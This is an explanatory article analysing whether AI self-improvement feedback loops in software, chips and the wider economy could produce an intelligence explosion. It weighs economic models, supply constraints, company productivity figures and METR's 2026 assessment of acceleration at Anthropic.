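Forethought calls these probabilities very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The slower types of explosion, lower in the table, are more likely because each type keeps the loops of those above it and adds another.

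The estimate for chips is based on history. Each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, while acceleration requires only slightly more than one. But that research included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and such a high return can't last long. At that rate, two more doublings of research would bring a thousandfold gain in computing per dollar. The central estimate for today's type of transistor leaves room for only about a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, so the rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing.

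Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which keeps the growth rate constant. If the robots also improve, growth speeds up. Scarce materials would slow it down, although Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for past scarcity.

### What AI has done for its own hardware

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models write programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next attempts. Google has used the system on several parts of its own computing.

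| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| A matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23 per cent faster, which cut training time by 1 per cent |
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing worldwide |
| A routine for attention | Up to 32.5 per cent faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, its own AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits; no figure for the gain |

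AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it runs on, so this is a real loop, but a weak one. The matrix routine must take up only about a twentieth of training time, so even if it took no time, the saving would be about 5 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ordinary research matches AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in about three days. With the data-centre gain added, the total is still less than a week of normal progress. The saving in labour may matter more, because tuning such a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

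Only the circuit belongs to the chip-technology loop, and the evidence for that loop has grown. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The system also took two days to find better rules for choosing what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. But Google has not published how much faster or more efficient its TPUs became, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong this loop is.

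An earlier dispute shows how hard such claims are to check. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a neural network could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. A team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, usually did better. The Google researchers replied that the team hadn't trained the network on other chips first and had used far less computing power. Google used the method for its TPUs, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those designs because they are secret. Two leaders of the original work, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design the chips that future AI runs on.

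A better design also has to go into production, and the new chips then have to replace or outnumber the old ones. If the stock of computing is growing 2.5-fold a year, a design that doubles the performance of every new chip makes the total after a year 60 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. If the stock isn't growing and a quarter of the chips wear out and are replaced each year, the same design adds only 25 per cent. The feedback loop from better chip designs is therefore much stronger when the supply of chips is growing fast.

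### Limits on supply

AI computing capacity is now growing more slowly than the 3.3-fold a year that Epoch AI estimates it has averaged since 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity buyers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that total capacity tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

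Companies would buy more if they could. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. Production can grow only as fast as its slowest step:

- Fabrication: TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced printing machines, and a new factory takes years to build.
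- Memory: Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. This was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry.
- Power: By late 2025, AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State at its peak.
- Capital: Chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown.

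These limits can ease quickly when a supplier has prepared for growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled.

Electricity will be harder to expand at that pace. If computing capacity grows 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year and chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, power use has to grow 1.8- to 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, which is near the top of that range. AI's thirty gigawatts is just under 1 per cent of the world's average electricity use, so at these rates AI would reach 10 per cent in about three or four years. After that, growth would depend on building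 power stations faster than the world ever has.

Money would also run short eventually. Epoch AI's sales and price data imply that buyers spent about $29 billion on AI chips in the third quarter of 2024, an annual rate of $116 billion. To keep sales of computing on trend, spending would have to grow 1.7-fold each year. After ten years it would reach about $23 trillion a year, a fifth of the world's current output. Investors won't supply that much unless AI makes the economy much larger.

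The physical room for more chips is far greater. Davidson and colleagues estimate it from the energy available. In early 2025, they put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and assumed it could rise a hundredfold. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, which they round down to five orders of magnitude. Collecting all of the Sun's output in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

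Five orders of magnitude is a theoretical limit set by sunlight. If the 3,000-fold figure refers to all the energy people use, it would take around a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Much more modest assumptions still leave considerable room for growth. Industry roadmaps imply that chips will become 17 times as efficient as a Rubin site. If they do, and AI takes 10 to 30 per cent of today's electricity, AI would have 200 to 600 times as much computing as in late 2025, all from ordinary silicon. That would be enough for about four to seven years of growth at recent rates.

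### Loops that accelerate only together

Loops that are too weak to speed up on their own can still do so when combined. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

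A small example with two quantities, software efficiency A and the stock of computing H, shows how this works:

dA/dt = k × A^0.7 × H^0.4

dH/dt = k × H^0.7 × A^0.4

The exponent 0.7 measures each loop's effect on itself, and because it is below 1, either loop fades if the other quantity stays fixed. The exponent 0.4 measures each loop's effect on the other. More chips speed up software research, and better software helps design chips or earns money to buy them. When A and H grow together, the exponents add up to 1.1, which is above 1, so growth speeds up.

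| Case | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, with chips fixed | 12 months | 15 months | 6.5 years |
| Both, with links of 0.2 | 12 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| Both, with links of 0.4 | 12 months | 11 months | 6 months |

The links have to work in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues explain that with several loops, the condition for acceleration is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of exponents is above 1. This eigenvalue is the combined exponent once all the quantities are growing in step. Here it is 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.4) = 1.1. If AI had no effect on the supply of chips, the second 0.4 would become zero and the eigenvalue would fall to 0.7, even if extra chips greatly helped software research.

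In one economic loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips to train an even more capable model. This loop could in principle accelerate even if humans wrote every algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues say that such effects are "self-evidently already occurring" within individual AI companies, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop and leave them out of their main calculation.

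In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors assume that AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The 5 per cent is the most striking part because it suggests that a little automation elsewhere could sustain a software feedback loop that would otherwise fade. The six-year date deserves much less weight, because if a new factory takes three years to build, there is time for only two rounds of building, which is too few for growth to become infinite.

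### What software can reach and what the hardware can run

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of the research loop from the infrastructure needed to run its results. He measures the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if below. For example, if a is 3 and σ is 2, R is 0.75 when half the benefit survives and 1.2 when 80 per cent does.

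In this model, extra chips or researchers speed up progress without changing R. Chips that investors would buy whatever AI achieves only raise the starting speed. But if AI's own earnings pay for the chips, buying them becomes part of an economic loop.

Burtsev then adds a physical limit: a company can deploy a system only if the infrastructure can supply the computing it needs. He assumes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) needs 100 times as much computing as artificial general intelligence (AGI). On his scale, AGI is halfway to the ceiling of the current research approach and ASI is four-fifths of the way. In one case, the world has twice the computing AGI needs when software reaches that level, so ASI can't be deployed until computing grows another 50-fold.

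Burtsev assumes that computing grows 28 per cent a year and applies the limit to a slow software scenario. The table extends the calculation to two of his faster scenarios and to the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold.

| Software scenario | AGI to ASI, software only | With computing growing 28 per cent a year | With computing growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak self-amplification | 11.8 years | 16 years | 11.8 years |
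| Temporary takeoff | 2.7 years | 16 years | 3.3 years |
| Rapid transition | 5 months | 16 years | 3.3 years |

When hardware is the bottleneck, a faster software loop makes no difference. The two faster scenarios differ sixfold in the speed of their software loops but take the same 3.3 years when computing grows at the recent rate. Burtsev emphasises that the numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows whether ASI would need 100 times the computing of AGI or less than AGI does. The scenarios also separate software from hardware too cleanly. If a company can't run a more capable system, that system can't do research, so scarce hardware would weaken the software loop as well as delay the use of the systems it produces. Burtsev acknowledges that this can happen but leaves it out of the scenarios.

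Even if software improvements alone stalled on a fixed stock of chips, progress would therefore continue as long as the stock kept growing. At recent rates, computing power grows tenfold every two to two and a half years. Forethought estimates that effective compute for training was doubling about every three months in early 2025, or growing tenfold in about ten months. If chips were the only source of improvement, progress would slow to less than half that pace. It could be faster if some methods found before or during the stall work only at larger scale, because more chips would also make those methods useful.

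A loop that runs through hardware is also much easier for outsiders to see. A company could double its software efficiency unnoticed, but it can't hide a new chip factory or power station. Epoch AI already tracks 86 AI data centres that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. The supply chain also crosses borders, so an AI-technology explosion would probably involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. Forethought expects this to spread power more widely than a software explosion would, since a few owners of chips and algorithms could not drive the process alone.

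## How strong the loop was in 2026

Outsiders can count chip factories and data centres, but they have to estimate the strength of the software loop from surveys, test scores and the few figures that AI companies publish. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop was getting stronger, but would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to accelerate without more chips or staff. Later that month Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimated that it fell short by a factor of 5 to 10. Most of the difference between these estimates could come from one assumption, about how much faster research goes when AI makes researchers more productive.

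### The 15 per cent threshold

The calculation follows an improvement in algorithmic efficiency round the loop. More efficient training produces a more capable model, the model adds to the research effort, and the extra effort finds further improvements. An elasticity describes each step, and the loop speeds up if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

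| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | About 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each grow about threefold a year |
| Response of research effort to capability | Unknown | Almost no usable data |
| Response of capability to efficiency | About 6.5 | How much higher models score when developers train them with more computing |

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks, so each extra point is the same proportional gain in capability. A response of 6.5 then means that ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points, and that adding one point takes about 17 per cent more effective compute.

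If better software supplies that 17 per cent and the return to research is 1, finding the next improvements at the same pace takes 17 per cent more research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore add at least that much research effort, or progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues write the threshold as 0.15 (1 divided by 6.5), or 15 per cent, which is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

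To estimate the actual gain per point, they look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. At that time nobody had clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and one influential study of experienced open-source developers found that it made them less productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in a survey the company published with its Claude Mythos Preview model. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9 per cent per point. At the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have been nearly twelvefold.

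At 9 per cent per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. The loop would then fade if chips and staff stopped growing, but it multiplies their effect while they keep growing. In the same equations, steady growth is 1 ÷ (1 − product) times as fast as it would be without AI's help, or about 2.3 times. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace and that AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the increase. That would fit a product a little under a half, although Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

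### How far the threshold could move

Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Plausible changes to the inputs raise or lower the threshold substantially.

| Change to the inputs | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| None | 15 per cent |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7 per cent |
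| AI coding agents average 5 per cent of research spending while their use grows 100-fold in six months | 21 per cent |
| Software raises capability half as much as the same proportional increase in chips | 31 per cent |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research using an older figure for growth in algorithmic efficiency, threefold a year, which covers only pretraining. This figure is probably too low, because the Epoch Capabilities Index scores finished models, which also benefit from post-training. If growth were tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the return would rise to 2.1. The threshold would then fall below the 9 per cent that the survey implies, and the loop would already be strong enough to accelerate. Forethought's range for a fixed stock of chips, 0.5 to 2, also leaves open whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate.

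Research effort is harder to count. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Spending reflects each input's importance only if companies have found the cheapest mix. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they use threefold for both staff and computing for experiments. No company has published what it spends on running AI researchers, and the calibration leaves out growth in that input. Including it would raise the estimate of effort for the same progress, which would lower the estimated return.

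The averaging also assumes that a unit of effort has the same effect whether it comes from people, experiments or AI. Otherwise, the record of human research would not be a guide to automated research. The record also has to come from a period of steady progress, because if AI has recently changed the pace, dividing one growth rate by the other no longer gives the right return.

The 6.5 comes from comparing the scores of models that used different amounts of training computing. Applying it to software requires assuming that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling the chips. But Gundlach and colleagues found that much past software progress helped only as training runs grew, so on a fixed stock of chips, better software might add fewer points than the calibration implies. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the 6.5 to stay roughly constant, because scores have risen in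 a nearly straight line against the logarithm of computing over many orders of magnitude.

### Why Naam's gap is larger

The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the 9 per cent estimate. It is Anthropic staff's own judgement of their productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They use it to show that even a generous figure falls short. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about early 2026, the median reported gain was 1.4-fold to twofold. Not all of those workers were at AI companies, and Anthropic's staff may well get more out of Claude than most people do, but the difference is large.

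The fourfold gain in the survey is also a gain in labour alone, and labour is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this, but their 9 per cent figure still uses the full gain. They also cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight in research is a third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold.

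Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He links his chart of the loop's strength to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which gives a gap of about that size when labour counts for only a third.

| Gain in staff productivity over 16 points | Labour's weight | Research effort gained per point | Product | How much stronger the loop must be |
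|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | All of research | 9 per cent | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Twofold | All of research | 4.4 per cent | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| Fourfold | One-third | 2.9 per cent | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| Twofold | One-third | 1.5 per cent | 0.09 | 11 times |

(The first row gives 1.8, where dividing the rounded 15 by 9 gives 1.7.)

The same paper also estimates the loop's strength without a survey. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues put that value at 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra point on the index is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If a tenth of research spending goes on running AI researchers, each point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The tenth is only an illustration,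 since nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and the 0.15 to 0.3 comes from a 2023 study of older models.

Both methods match Naam's range, which may be a coincidence. But they show that someone can accept the whole model and still find a gap several times wider than 1.7, just by assuming that AI helps researchers with only part of their work. Ho and Whitfill made the same kind of correction when they divided their estimates of the return to research by three. On the threefold estimate of software progress, 5 is a more defensible figure than 1.7. At Ho's faster estimate of tenfold a year, a loop that looked 5.3 times too weak would be about 2.5 times too weak.

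Naam expects very rapid progress without a sudden explosion, but says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also argued there was no sign of acceleration, but a few weeks later METR reported one at Anthropic.

### Why the response may be rising

The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to very useful in research. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published the repeated measurements that would show when the gain came. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

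Under the spending method, the response also rises as companies hand more of their research to AI, because AI's share of the spending goes up. If the value of capability is at the top of its range, AI would have to account for about half of research spending before the loop could accelerate, while at the bottom even the entire budget would fall slightly short. A higher return to research would lower both thresholds.

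Other changes could lower the response. If AI researchers get faster and so spend more of their time waiting for experiments, each further gain in capability adds less. METR's two authors call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

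### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures on AI's part in their research. None of them directly measures the response that the calibration needs.

| Figure | How the company made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code as of May 2026 | A count of code accepted into the company's codebase | Who wrote the code |
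| Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | A count of lines | How much code there is |
| Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | How much work staff delegate |
| Coding inference's share of OpenAI's research computing rose 100-fold in six months | A comparison of how OpenAI used its own computing | How much computing the agents use |

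The figures on code, which come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, have kept rising. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company stated in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. If research productivity had risen by anything like that, it would be obvious in the models. Anthropic's staff reported only a fourfold gain in productivity when their code output had already multiplied several times over. AI makes code easier to produce, so engineers use more of it, including for jobs that would not have been worth doing by hand.

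*When AI builds itself* also compares Claude with human researchers in choosing what to do next in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time. This is a more relevant measure of the loop's strength than a count of lines of code. But choosing between two next steps is a small part of running a research programme, and the figure doesn't show how much the better choices were worth.

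The 26 per cent comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. "Led" means that Claude did most of the directing under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models as judges. They can rate far more work than people could read, but they might all misjudge what counts as leading in the same way. Even if the ratings are right, the effect on speed could be modest. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the same staff would get through about 1.35 times as much. For them to get through four times as much, Claude would have to do 75 per cent of the work instantly. The total gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and some of the work it leads may be work that nobody would have done before.

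Level 5, the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart, is still at zero. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes level 5 to mean full autonomy on a single task, which is far short of a model building its own successor. He argues that companies will give AI whatever work they can specify as a task, leaving people the essential but hard-to-specify work in between. His example is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He also worries that researchers who all consult similar models will end up with similar ideas.

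His precedent is a good reason not to read 26 per cent as a quarter of the way to an explosion, but it is weaker as a forecast. Ordinary software companies have to find out what customers want, while much AI research aims at a score that a program can compute, so an agent can go further on it without help.

OpenAI gave its 100-fold figure in the July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6. A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1 per cent or less, so the increase could have been from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would have very different implications for the loop. The figure does show that OpenAI came to think coding agents were worth far more of its computing, since chips running agents can't be used for experiments. It doesn't measure how much research the agents produced with that computing.

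Data from inside the companies can also count against a strong loop. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with real work on how long a task AI could complete in 80 per cent of attempts. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The calibration depends on how fast usefulness grows, not on its level, so the gap matters only if it changes. Naam finds that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, each point on the index has been adding less real research ability than the benchmarks suggest.

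### Diminishing returns to automated optimisation

In *Expenditure Horizon*, published in July 2026, METR measured how much optimisation an agent can do for a given amount of money. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly. METR plotted the agent's speed-up against the cost of running it and of the chips for its experiments, then compared this with the speed-up the same money would buy in human labour. From interviews with contestants, METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The expenditure horizon is the level of spending at which the two curves cross and people become better value than the agent.

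The agents did well at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Their horizon was at most about $3,000, which buys a training speed-up of only 1.2 per cent when spent on human labour. If that price held, doubling the training speed would cost roughly $175,000 in human labour.

The comparison has weak points. The human price comes from contestants' recollections, and the agent's curve comes from a single run, although METR remeasured its intermediate results and had the contest's maintainer judge whether its changes were good enough to accept. The models are also out of date. The Decoder notes that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came too late for the study. Anthropic says that Opus 5 gets similar results with 26 per cent fewer steps, which would make an agent cheaper but might not let it keep improving for longer. Prime Intellect's later runs are more relevant, since about half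 of Fable 5's improvement on a similar task came after the first day. Newer models therefore seem to level off later, at least on this kind of problem.

Cunningham and colleagues treat cheaper inference as a separate feedback loop, which could push the system past the threshold even when capability gains alone aren't enough. METR's result suggests that this loop is weak. If an agent has stopped finding improvements after spending $3,000, making it cheaper to run saves money but helps it find few further improvements.

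Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D*, compare the same pattern to a harvest in which agents quickly pick the fruit within reach, after which further searching yields almost nothing. Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements of equal value, and an agent can find 20 of them. If each $1,000 of search finds half of those it has left to find, the first $1,000 finds ten, the next finds five, and the fifth finds less than one. Running twice as many copies of the agent would find the same 20 sooner, but a better model that could find 40 would have 20 new ones to find.

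On this view, the loop would advance in spurts. Each new model would bring a burst of easy improvements, and progress would then slow until the next model arrived. The loop would continue only if each burst improved the next model enough for it to find improvements that the previous one could not.

A spurt can also end because AI speeds up only part of the process. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1 per cent gain in that step's efficiency raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once the step is ten times as efficient, the whole process is 1.8 times as efficient, and a further 1 per cent gain in the step adds only 0.09 per cent. Once the step is a hundred times as efficient, the same gain adds 0.01 per cent. A loop that passed the threshold early in such a spurt could fall well below it within the same year, unless AI also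 learned to improve the other step.

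## How to test a claim about an intelligence explosion

A self-improvement loop can rise above the threshold for acceleration and fall back below it within a year, so a few months of fast or slow progress are easy to misread. Six questions help to test claims that an intelligence explosion has begun, is near or is impossible.

- Did computing stay fixed? More chips speed up progress whether or not AI is improving itself. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient every year, while training computing grows threefold one year and 27-fold the next. Effective compute grows ninefold and then 81-fold. That is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, but software hasn't sped up at all.
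- Does the measure allow the conclusion? The same progress can look steady on one scale and ever faster on another.
- Is the gain narrow or broad? Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate at improving algorithms without accelerating at the work that matters to the wider economy. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds 10 points to a coding score, but adds 10, then 5, then 2.5 points to a score for running a business. The loop could speed up while the business score levels off.
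- Did the growth rate rise, or only the level? Suppose an index normally gains 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds 10 more. The index gains 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, and then goes back to 15.
- How long is a round of the loop, and is it getting shorter? Doubling times don't answer this. If three successive rounds of three months multiply efficiency by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from three months to 1.5 and then to 0.75, but every round takes as long as before.
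- Does a claim of impossibility rest on physics, present engineering or a past trend? Landauer's limit on erasing bits is physics. The shortage of memory bandwidth on current chips is engineering, and other designs can relieve it. The belief that nothing could lower the exponent for 3SUM rested on decades of failed attempts, and it was wrong.

### How the scale changes the answer

Researchers usually rate chess programs by Elo score, and some papers conclude that chess AI improves only linearly. Ord points out that an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78 per cent a year.

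The choice of scale can even reverse the direction of the change, as in one of Ord's examples, where a score grows as the tenth power of time.

| Year | Score | Gain over the year | Logarithm of the score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 0 | |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 58,025 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 989,527 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

Someone who plots the score sees progress speeding up, while someone who plots its logarithm sees progress slowing down.

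Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, on the same date. But some measures go to infinity when nothing extraordinary has happened. Suppose a system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. At first it attempts ten tasks for every failure. The number rises to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and after ten months it is infinite. Over the same period, the share of tasks it gets right rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the hole's edge that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

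Even with a good measure, returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will end in a singularity, because that depends on the returns at every level of ability, including levels no system has reached. Ord still treats more-than-proportional returns as some evidence for an explosion and less-than-proportional returns as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the returns are changing and how short each round of the loop can become. Near the threshold, small measurement errors can change the forecast completely.

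Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no measure with equal steps. One more point on a benchmark could be a trivial gain or a huge one. If Lewis is right, the claim that AI capability is improving "twice as fast" has no fixed meaning.

Measuring progress in years of past improvement avoids part of this problem. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined rapid acceleration as a year that brings as much improvement as the previous three, which ran from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Whether a model has reached a given level doesn't depend on the scale. The scale still affects estimates of the level the old trend would have reached in three years, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another.

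### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

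The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the public version, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models that took different tests can be compared. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then compares the slopes.

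METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI's help alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace with AI's contribution alone, at 80 per cent |
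|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95 per cent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the bottom row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The 80 per cent is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

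Readers can't check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

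The assessment doesn't test what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration. But steady growth can still support a faster pace, and Anthropic's computing kept growing. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but he has moved only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. This is because a speed-up of about twofold rules out strong computing bottlenecks but not ones that take effect later.

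The earlier formula for combining chips and labour can be used to estimate how much more AI could speed up research. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and two-thirds of the weight on chips, unlimited labour could raise the pace of research at most 1.5-fold. METR's main estimate of AI's contribution, 1.7, is already above that ceiling, although the bottom of its range is not. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at the same elasticity and 5.7 at an elasticity of 0.71, and METR's main estimate is below both.

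The gain may also be narrow. METR's conclusion concerns well-specified tasks, which companies can most easily turn into training exercises. Progress on these tasks could improve the part of the loop that optimises code but barely change the part that chooses research directions.

It is harder to tell whether the growth rate rose or only the level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make that explanation much less plausible. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found they also fit a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Two of the unreleased models are probably versions of public ones, so they may add little independent evidence.

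More data should help distinguish these explanations. METR's recent trend is 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. The index should go back to gaining about 15 points a year if Mythos Preview brought only a one-time jump, or gain about 25 a year if dprkay's fit is right.

Neither result would show that the acceleration compounds, because one change of pace is compatible with a single lasting speed-up. Cotra argues that, if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Evidence of compounding would be a second doubling of the pace that took less time than the first, without faster growth in chips or staff.

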